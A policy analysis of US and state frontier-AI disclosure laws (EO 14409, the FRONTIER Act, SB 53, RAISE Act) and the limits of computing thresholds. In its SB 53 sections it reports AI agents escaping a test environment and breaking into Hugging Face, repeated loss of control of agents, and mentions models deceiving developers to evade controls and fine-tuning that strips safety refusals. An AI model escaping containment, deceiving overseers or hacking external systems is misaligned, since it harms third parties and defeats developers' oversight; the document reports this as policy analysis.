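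On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which developers may give the government 30 days to examine a new model before they release it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. Defense One (2026) reported that an earlier version had asked for 90 days, and that the administration dropped it after the industry complained of overregulation. The order forbids agencies from requiring licences or approval before release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) interpreted the order as an attempt to learn about advanced systems without a formal approval process.

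The 2026 order selects models by their cyber capabilities, measured by a classified benchmark, rather than by computation. This could catch an efficient model that a computing threshold would miss. The order also gives officials the model itself to test, which is more useful than a developer's description. But the Congressional Research Service warns that the order could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or 30 days is too short.

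It is unclear how voluntary this is in practice. The Congressional Research Service also mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer that knows this might cooperate to stay on good terms with officials, or hesitate to show them anything alarming.

The White House Accord of September 2026 deals mostly with arrangements within the companies, so it doesn't replace the reports that Biden's order required. The accord does leave room for legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

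### The FRONTIER Act and the new Congress

The most detailed proposal for a federal reporting duty comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their first draft, in June 2026, would have preempted state laws on AI model development for three years and required large developers to report critical safety incidents to a federal AI centre, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

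In July they introduced a more demanding bill, the FRONTIER Act. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places heavier duties on large developers, defined as those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, both over the previous three years. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), large developers would have to register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would keep a public register of developers. They would also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and pay for an annual independent audit.

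Every developer above the computing threshold would have to publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks by the time it releases the model. Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents to the Under Secretary. These include the theft of model weights, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, even if no harm follows. Large developers would have to report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally.

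The duty concerning internal models comes closest to the cryptography case, but the bill defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must also involve one of a few listed dangers, such as help with a cyber weapon that isn't publicly available. A company that had found a weakness in widely used encryption could argue that the weakness didn't meet this definition, particularly if it believed there was no immediate threat.

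The bill does not seem to revive the advance notice of training that Biden's order required. The government would learn from registration which companies are at the frontier, but not what each of them plans to train next. The bill is stronger than the order in other respects. Breaches of the reporting and verification duties would carry penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would have to give a licensed verification organisation access to their unredacted records. If that organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could order the developer to suspend development or use of the model. Violating such an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day.

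In exchange, states could not impose new obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing or incident reporting. The summary names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. Material from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presents this as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. State attorneys general could still choose to receive the federal reports and help enforce the Act. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the duties to publish a plan and commission an audit would begin no earlier than a year after enactment. If preemption began immediately, there could be less disclosure in the interim than there is now.

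The bill went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce and was still there in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that senators were meanwhile negotiating a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. Those talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

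The midterm elections in November gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) describes their plans for new legislation, and Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argued that the party could not wait until 2028 to act. The FRONTIER Act will lapse unless both houses pass it before the present Congress ends on 3 January, so its sponsors would probably have to reintroduce it.

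Trump can still veto any bill Congress passes. The morning after the election, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, put the Democrats' possible totals at 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so Democrats would still need 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the veto threat to favour light regulation. A bill that combines federal reporting with preemption may have the best chance, because Trump has been asking for preemption since 2025 and the FRONTIER Act already has sponsors from both parties.

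## What must developers publish under California's SB 53?

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026, while Congress is still debating a federal disclosure law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. A year earlier he had vetoed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, and convened a group of experts to propose an alternative. An analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047.

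SB 53 requires developers to describe their precautions publicly. The state can sue the largest developers for failing to follow their own descriptions or for misleading people about them. The law doesn't require state approval for models or limit what they can do.

### Frontier developers and large frontier developers

The enacted text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a *frontier model* as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The count includes any later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification by the developer. The company in the European example, which used 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, would be below the threshold. If it later added 4 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, the total would reach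 1.02 × 10^26 and the law would apply.

A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained such a model, or has begun training one and intends to use that much computation. A frontier developer is *large* if it and its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| Duty | All frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes |
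| Publish a report when releasing a model | Basic facts only | Basic facts and summaries of risk assessments |
| Send Cal OES summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements | About catastrophic risk and how they manage it | Also about whether they follow their framework |
| Protect whistleblowers | No retaliation or gagging | Also an anonymous internal channel |
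| Civil penalty under SB 53's disclosure rules | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

Under the last row, a start-up with plenty of investors' money but little revenue could train a model as large as any rival's and have to publish only the basic facts. If it published nothing, SB 53 would impose no fine, though the Attorney General might still be able to sue under California's general law against unlawful business practices.

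### The published framework

A large developer must write a *frontier AI framework* covering *catastrophic risk*, publish it on its website and comply with it. To count as catastrophic under SB 53, a risk must involve death, injury or damage on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act. It must also come from a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

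The Act lists ten topics that the framework must cover. The developer must explain how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, and how it reviews those precautions before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house. It must also describe how it uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights, responds to safety incidents, and manages the risk that a model used internally will evade the company's oversight. The remaining topics are technical standards, internal governance, and the process for updating the framework.

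The Act sets no minimum standard for most of this. For example, a developer must describe its approach to outside assessment, but could presumably write that it seldom uses any.

Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. They can also change them, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The law's text doesn't require them to publish before acting on the change. A company could apparently relax a rule on 1 June, release a model under the relaxed rule on 5 June, and publish the new framework on 1 July. Until then, outsiders would be checking the model against a framework the company no longer used.

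### The report at launch

A developer must also publish a *transparency report* before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Deploying means making the model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Giving third parties access mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate the model doesn't count.

Every frontier developer must publish its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses, and any general restrictions on those uses. Most of this would appear on an ordinary product page. A large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can include all of this in its *system card*,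 the technical document that developers commonly publish with a new model.

The report is due on launch day, so it may give the public no earlier warning than the developer's own announcement. It does add information, because a company that would rather publicise its test scores must also summarise its findings on catastrophic risk. It can also apply to more launches than the European notice, because California requires a report for each substantially modified version, not just for each pre-training run. But developers set out in their own frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial.

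A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the full version for five years, so an investigator who doubts a redaction can ask for it.

### Internal models

Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their frontier models internally. They must do this every three months unless they choose another reasonable schedule and inform Cal OES in writing. No other part of SB 53 routinely gives the state information about models the public can't use yet.

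How much the state learns from this duty depends on the developer, which has to summarize only what it assessed. The Act doesn't require the summary to include the model's name, training computation or capabilities.

Such a summary might well omit something like the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026. SB 53 counts a cyberattack as catastrophic only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, but the obvious danger from a weak cipher is that people will exploit it.

 

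The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and Cal OES must limit access to staff who need to see them. The Act allows Cal OES and the Attorney General to forward incident reports and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the Governor or the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries. They also don't feature in the anonymised annual reports that state offices must produce from 2027. Outsiders would therefore struggle to learn whether a developer had sent any.

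### No duty to report a training run

SB 53 doesn't require anyone to disclose that a training run has started or has passed 10^26 operations. The company in the previous section's example, which decided on 1 March 2027 to train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, would have to notify the European Commission within two weeks but wouldn't have to notify California of the training run. If the company began using the model internally in July, Cal OES might receive a summary of the risks by October. If it launched the model on 4 October, the public would get the transparency report that day.

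A company with enough revenue must publish a framework once it begins training its first frontier model, so a new framework on its website suggests that it has started or is about to. This indirect signal works only once per company, and the framework doesn't have to say when the training began or how large the model is. Smaller developers don't have to publish a framework.

According to another analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the bill required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. These audits would have helped the state check what developers wrote, but the enacted law does not require them.

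The state relies partly on insiders to report problems. SB 53 protects *covered employees*, those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not stop them from going to the Attorney General or a federal authority, or punish them for it, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the disclosures with officers and directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that whistleblowing contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

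These protections cover a fairly small group. An engineer who runs the training cluster may not be a covered employee, although California's general whistleblower law still applies. Developers also have no duty to report a training run, so an employee who revealed a secret one would not necessarily be exposing a breach of SB 53.

### How publicity acquires legal weight

Before SB 53, a developer that published a safety policy and later ignored it risked little beyond embarrassment and liability under the general law on deceptive business practices. Now a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework violates the Act. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's frontier models or its management of that risk. This rule isn't limited to official filings, so it seems to cover blog posts and interviews. It exempts statements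 that were reasonable and made in good faith.

A developer that lies about its precautions now risks a penalty, which is an improvement for anyone who relies on its announcements. But that risk also gives the company's lawyers a reason to cut specific promises from the framework, since vague promises are harder to break. A company that announces nothing has made no false statement, though leaving an important fact out of a statement can make it misleading.

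Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation. The maximum of $1 million would be 0.2% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold and 0.005% for a company with revenue of $20 billion. The EU's maximum is 3%. The Act doesn't specify how to count violations, and unlike the FRONTIER Act, it doesn't set penalties per day.

### The complaints about OpenAI

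The first public dispute over SB 53 came within six weeks of its taking effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. At that level, OpenAI's policy at the time, the Preparedness Framework, called for special safeguards against a model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not put them in place.

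OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk was combined with *long-range autonomy*, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

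The exemption for good-faith statements wouldn't settle this argument, because it covers what a developer tells people, not whether it followed its framework. The case would depend on what the framework required, and OpenAI wrote both the framework and the later clarification. A court might be reluctant to let a company resolve an ambiguity in its own favour on the day it releases the model. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

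In May OpenAI published a separate document for regulators, its *Frontier Governance Framework*. It appears to serve both EU and California law, because its table of contents uses the EU's term "systemic risk" and California's "critical safety incident". It sets out risk tiers in four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

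The Midas Project's next complaint, in September, was about those tiers. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the framework commits OpenAI to assign each new model a tier from one to three in every category. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September included no tiers. OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under the older Preparedness Framework and given Astra its highest rating for cyber risk. But the Midas Project said the older framework does not assess loss of control, even though OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment.

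OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements".

This complaint looks harder to answer than the one in February. A large developer has to summarise the assessments it made under its framework. If OpenAI assigned the tiers but left them out, the summaries may be incomplete, and if it never assigned them, it may not have followed the framework. OpenAI could argue that the Preparedness Framework covers the same ground, or that it never promised to publish the tiers. The missing tier for harmful manipulation probably matters least, since SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes loss of control but not manipulation.

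Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, has said the law sets a low bar, because a company chooses its own plan and then only has to follow it and be honest about it. The complaints still show the value of publication. A small nonprofit could compare OpenAI's promises with its system cards without a subpoena, which would have been impossible if OpenAI had only filed a confidential notice.

### The Attorney General's lawsuit

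Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a July incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public-nuisance law, but not SB 53. According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), SB 53 did not cover the attack, and Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers that a mistake.

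Under the older laws, the state can ask the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits, while SB 53's enforcement section provides only for penalties. But the older laws' penalties are smaller. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) puts them at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so it would take 400 violations to equal one maximum penalty under SB 53.

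Much of the complaint still resembles an SB 53 case. Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed 27 incidents. If so, a compulsory investigation uncovered about three times as many incidents as OpenAI had disclosed voluntarily. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had been transparent in addressing it (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

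Attorney General Bonta's office may still bring a case under SB 53. When it subpoenaed OpenAI in September, it said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). It has also planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" (Hirst and Hossain, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*).

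### Trusting and verifying

The fullest defence of California's approach is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. The report argues that governments may entrench bad policies if they regulate AI too early, and may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better rules later. It relies on companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies verify the companies' claims.

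So far the law relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. Cal OES can review the reports it receives, but SB 53 gives it no power to inspect a developer or test a model. The Attorney General can investigate, though the complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company answered subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. Ziosi and colleagues want California to strengthen its evaluation capacity and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

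They also expect that early decisions about which companies to cover and how detailed the frameworks should be will shape California's policy for years. Two members of the writing group now have a direct role in the outcome because one has since joined Cal OES and the other has joined Anthropic.

### New York and Illinois

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and two have followed it. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, its rules on frameworks and transparency reports are much like SB 53's, but it creates a dedicated office within the Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. They must file a statement with that office identifying themselves and their owners, which California doesn't require. The filings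 will give New York a list of the companies it supervises, but they don't cover individual training runs. The act's maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations.

Illinois has adopted similar rules in SB 315. A second or third state law of this kind requires little new writing from a national developer, but it adds another attorney general who can compare the company's published framework with what it did.

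### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people and companies speak. Opponents of disclosure laws rely on *X Corp. v. Bonta*, which challenged a California law requiring large social media companies to report how they defined and moderated hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar material. In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they forced companies to express views on politically contested subjects. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce them.

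SB 53 may be more vulnerable under *NetChoice v. Bonta*, which the same court decided a month earlier. That case concerned a law that made online businesses assess whether their services could expose children to harmful material. The court held that requiring companies to give opinions about such harms was probably unconstitutional, even though the reports were confidential. A developer could argue that SB 53 likewise makes it give opinions about a disputed danger. Experts disagree sharply about whether a model might escape human control, and a developer's framework has to address that possibility even if the developer doesn't take it seriously.

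California's best reply is that SB 53 concerns a company's own product and procedures. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* in 1985, courts have given governments more freedom to make businesses disclose factual, uncontroversial information about what they sell. SB 53 requires a developer to report what it tests for, what it found and what it did, without telling it which risks are likely or what to think of them. Testing whether a program can help to build a weapon is also much less like an editor's work than deciding which political posts to remove. The ban on misleading statements is even easier to defend when a company is promoting its product, because the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising.

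The first major test for AI involves another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's xAI sued in December 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In its complaint, xAI also argues that the law compels speech, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*. In March 2026 the trial court refused to suspend the law while the case continued. Sokhansanj, in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had published their summaries without suing, but that other developers could use xAI's arguments against future transparency laws.

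The trade-secret argument is weaker against SB 53 because the law allows redactions. The free-speech argument is strongest against the framework and the risk assessments, which require developers to exercise judgement, and much weaker against the release date or the list of supported languages. California did not require developers to give notice when a training run passes 10^26 operations. That duty might be among the easiest to defend in court, because the notice would also state a plain fact about a company's own conduct.

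## Which models does a computing threshold catch?

The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the American thresholds of 10^26 FLOP all apply to training computation. Lawmakers had few other options if they wanted to hear about a model early. Nobody can test an untrained model, but its developer has already decided roughly how large to make it, how much data to use and how many chips to reserve, and those decisions determine how much computation the training will take.

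Computation also tracks capability, at least loosely, because developers use it to train larger models on more data, and both tend to improve performance. The European Commission chose this measure partly because it combines model size and the amount of data in one number that providers can estimate fairly easily, though the Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy". The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* estimates that training a model at 10^25 FLOP costs tens of millions of euros, so a threshold at that level leaves out universities and most start-ups.

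### Two ways to count

The first method starts from the model's design. A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and its *parameters* are the numbers that training adjusts. For every token, each parameter takes part in about six operations. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, help produce the model's output, and the other four help work out how to adjust the model. The total is therefore

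C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training computation in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly four times the EU threshold and well under the American one.

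The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 five months later. It is a *mixture of experts*, a design that sends each token through only part of the model. About 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are active for any one token, so P should be 37 billion. With 14.8 trillion tokens, the total is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10^25 and wrongly put the model above the threshold. The Commission offers the formula only for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Both models are now far behind the most advanced ones, but they make good examples because their developers published the figures.

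The second method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is the length of the run in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed, and U is *utilisation*, the average share of that peak the chip achieves. In one example, the Commission uses Nvidia's H100 chip, which has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, and assumes 50% utilisation. At that rate, 100,000 chips together perform about 4.9 × 10^19 operations a second.

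| 100,000 chips at 50% utilisation | Peak operations a second, per chip | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 9.89 × 10^14 | 56 hours | 23 days |
| Nvidia B200, from the next generation | About 2.25 × 10^15 | 25 hours | 10 days |

A company with this much hardware could pass the EU threshold in a few days. The speeds in the table are for 16-bit arithmetic, and these chips can do less precise 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so a developer that switched entirely to 8-bit arithmetic could reach the threshold in about half the time.

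### How many models are above each threshold?

By mid-2025 the research organisation Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it believed were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and 22 more that it thought were below the threshold but couldn't rule out. It had high-precision estimates for only nine of the 33. It had no figure for another eight, which it included because of their performance and their developers' resources.

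For many of the rest, Epoch inferred the computation from benchmark scores. When it tried this on models whose computation it already knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but Epoch estimated 1.5 × 10^25 from its scores, which would have put it above the EU threshold. A provider can get a much more accurate figure by counting its own chips, but outsiders would need something other than benchmark scores to check it.

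Only two models on the list had estimates above 10^26. Epoch put xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, but called the second figure speculative.

More recent numbers are forecasts. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its conservative scenario and about 80 in its aggressive one. Its central projection for 2030 was 235 models, with a range from 61 to 528. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecast between 103 and 306 models above the EU threshold by the end of 2028.

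Epoch's projection leaves out models that nobody has announced. It also counts training runs, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built from V3, count as one model. The Commission counts models for notification in a similar way. Epoch's count would understate the number of reports due in California, where each substantially modified version needs its own report.

If these forecasts are roughly right, the EU threshold will soon do little to identify the most advanced models. Epoch estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A company that used the same amount today would have to notify the Commission, and then either accept duties written for the most capable models or argue that its model isn't one of them.

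### Cheaper training

A fixed threshold can also miss models it should catch. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with less than a tenth of the computation used for Llama 3.1 405B, yet in DeepSeek's own tests it did at least as well on most benchmarks. If the EU duty had applied in 2024, it would have required Meta but not DeepSeek to notify the Commission.

The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* estimates that the efficiency of training methods often doubles every 16 months. At that pace, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in about four and a half years. The 16-month figure may not hold, but any steady improvement would eventually have the same effect. The researcher Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted" because the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and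 changes quickly.

The Commission doesn't count exploratory research towards a model's computing total if the research improves the model only through what people learn from it. A company could use 10^26 FLOP on experiments, discover a method that needs less computing, train a leading model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and have no duty to notify. Counting the experiments would be hard, though, because one discovery may improve every model the company trains afterwards.

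The rules differ in how they treat other techniques:

| Computation used for | EU guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Generating training data with a model | Counts, unless the data is public | Not mentioned |
| Training the model that generated the data | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts, except for training separate reward models | Counts |
| Answering users after release | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
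| Later training by the same developer | Counts | Counts, if it is a material modification |
| Later training by another company | Makes that company a provider if it exceeds a third of the original | Apparently matters only if that company itself uses more than 10^26 |
| Weights merged or reused from earlier models | The training behind them counts | Not specified beyond the rule on modifications |

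### Training on another model's outputs

In *distillation*, a developer trains a new model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). The student can gain much of the teacher's ability for a small share of the cost.

Suppose a company uses a teacher the size of Llama 3.1 405B to write a trillion tokens, then trains a student with 30 billion parameters on them. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the teacher uses 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Training the student takes another 1.8 × 10^23. Together, the two steps use just under 10^24 FLOP, about a fortieth of what it took to train the teacher. That total is a tenth of the EU threshold, so the company doesn't have to give notice.

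The Commission counts outputs that the developer generates and throws away. If the company had the teacher generate ten tokens for every one it kept, the total would rise to about 8.3 × 10^24, close to but still below the threshold. Publishing the data would apparently remove the teacher's share from the total, because the Commission doesn't count the generation of public data. It reasons that developers may be unable to tell such data from anything else on the internet.

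Two arguments support leaving out the teacher's training. A developer that buys outputs from a rival may not know how much computation the rival used, and counting the teacher's training in full would require notification of even a tiny student of a very large model. But the exclusion means a company could build a model close to the frontier without making the large training run that the threshold is meant to detect.

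### Reinforcement learning and computation at the time of use

In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts at tasks can use most of the computation, while adjusting the model uses relatively little. The Commission's guidelines don't list the attempts separately, but they cover all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, so the attempts should count. A developer that uses a lot of computation for this kind of training will therefore reach the thresholds as it would with other kinds of training.

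A smaller amount of extra training can still have a large effect. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that very little extra training can teach a model to benefit from longer reasoning. The model then does more *inference*, the computation it performs each time someone uses it. It might reason for an hour before answering, or make a thousand attempts and submit the best.

*Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing computing thresholds and found that none imposes any duty based on inference. It suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might require only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length and tries repeatedly. These figures are illustrative, but a reduction of that size would take a model's training compute from the American threshold to a tenth of the European one.

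*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* recommends counting inference in any measure of a model's performance. This makes sense for judging a finished model, but it doesn't work well for advance notice. The amount of inference depends on what customers ask for, since one may want a recipe and another may have the model work on a proof for a week. The developer can't give a figure for this before training starts. A regulator could ask for test results at several levels of inference compute, but only once there was a model to test.

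### Modifying an existing model

*Beyond Training* summarises work by Pistillo and Villalobos, who identified four ways to reach frontier capabilities while staying under a training threshold. A developer can use heavy inference, fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, or enlarge a trained model and continue training it (*model expansion*).

The EU guidelines deal with reuse and expansion fairly well. A developer that merges several models, or starts from existing weights, has to count the computation that produced them. Merging three models trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP each would give a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold before any further training.

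Fine-tuning by another company is harder to catch. It typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. For Llama 3.1 405B, 1% is 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP, but a modifier would need more than 1.3 × 10^25 to exceed the Commission's threshold of one-third of the original model's computation. If the modifier doesn't know that computation and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a third of 10^25, about 3.3 × 10^24, which ordinary fine-tuning would also rarely reach.

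The Commission set the test as a proportion because the same change takes more computing on a larger model, and it wanted to treat modifiers of large and small models alike. The proportion is a reasonable measure of how much work someone has done, but a poor guide to danger. A short round of fine-tuning can remove a model's trained refusals to help with weapons, and under this test the company that did it would not have to notify the Commission. The Commission would know from the original developer's notice that the underlying model existed, but not what others had made from it.

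### Triggers based on capability, spending or the company

A capability trigger would cover models based on what they can do. The voluntary federal testing programme and the European Commission's power to designate models already work this way, at least in part. Such a trigger could also catch a distilled model or one that relies on heavy inference.

One drawback is that the hypothetical company that reserved its chips in March 2027 could not run most of the tests until it finished pre-training in July. The results also depend on how hard the testers try, and a developer that would rather not file has a reason to try less. Regulators must choose the tests in advance, too, and a benchmark for biological weapons would not have revealed the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026.

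Spending is easier to forecast. The Reason Foundation describes a 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act that covered models above 10^26 FLOP with training costs of about $100 million, along with some smaller models that cost at least $5 million. A Michigan bill set no computing threshold and applied to any company that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. As chips become cheaper, it takes more computation to reach a fixed spending threshold.

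A model's training cost depends on which expenses are counted. DeepSeek put the cost of training DeepSeek-V3 at about $5.6 million, based on a rental price for its chips and excluding earlier research and experiments. Including salaries and failed runs would make the figure much higher. A company that owns its chips could also make a model look cheap by setting a low internal price for using them.

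The Michigan bill's first condition applied to the company as a whole. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists developer-focused rules like this among the alternatives to classifying models one by one. Under such a rule, a company above a certain size would have to report on all its advanced work. It could not avoid the duty by distilling a model or keeping one in-house, and a discovery made during testing could be reportable even if the model had used little computation. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act partly take this approach, using revenue or spending to place heavier duties on large developers, but a company still has to pass the computing threshold first.

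A spending test, like SB 53's revenue test, is unreliable for newcomers because it measures company size. It might also cover a large retailer that builds nothing near the frontier. Legislators would need rules about subsidiaries and joint ventures, or a company could avoid the test by moving its AI work into a smaller entity.

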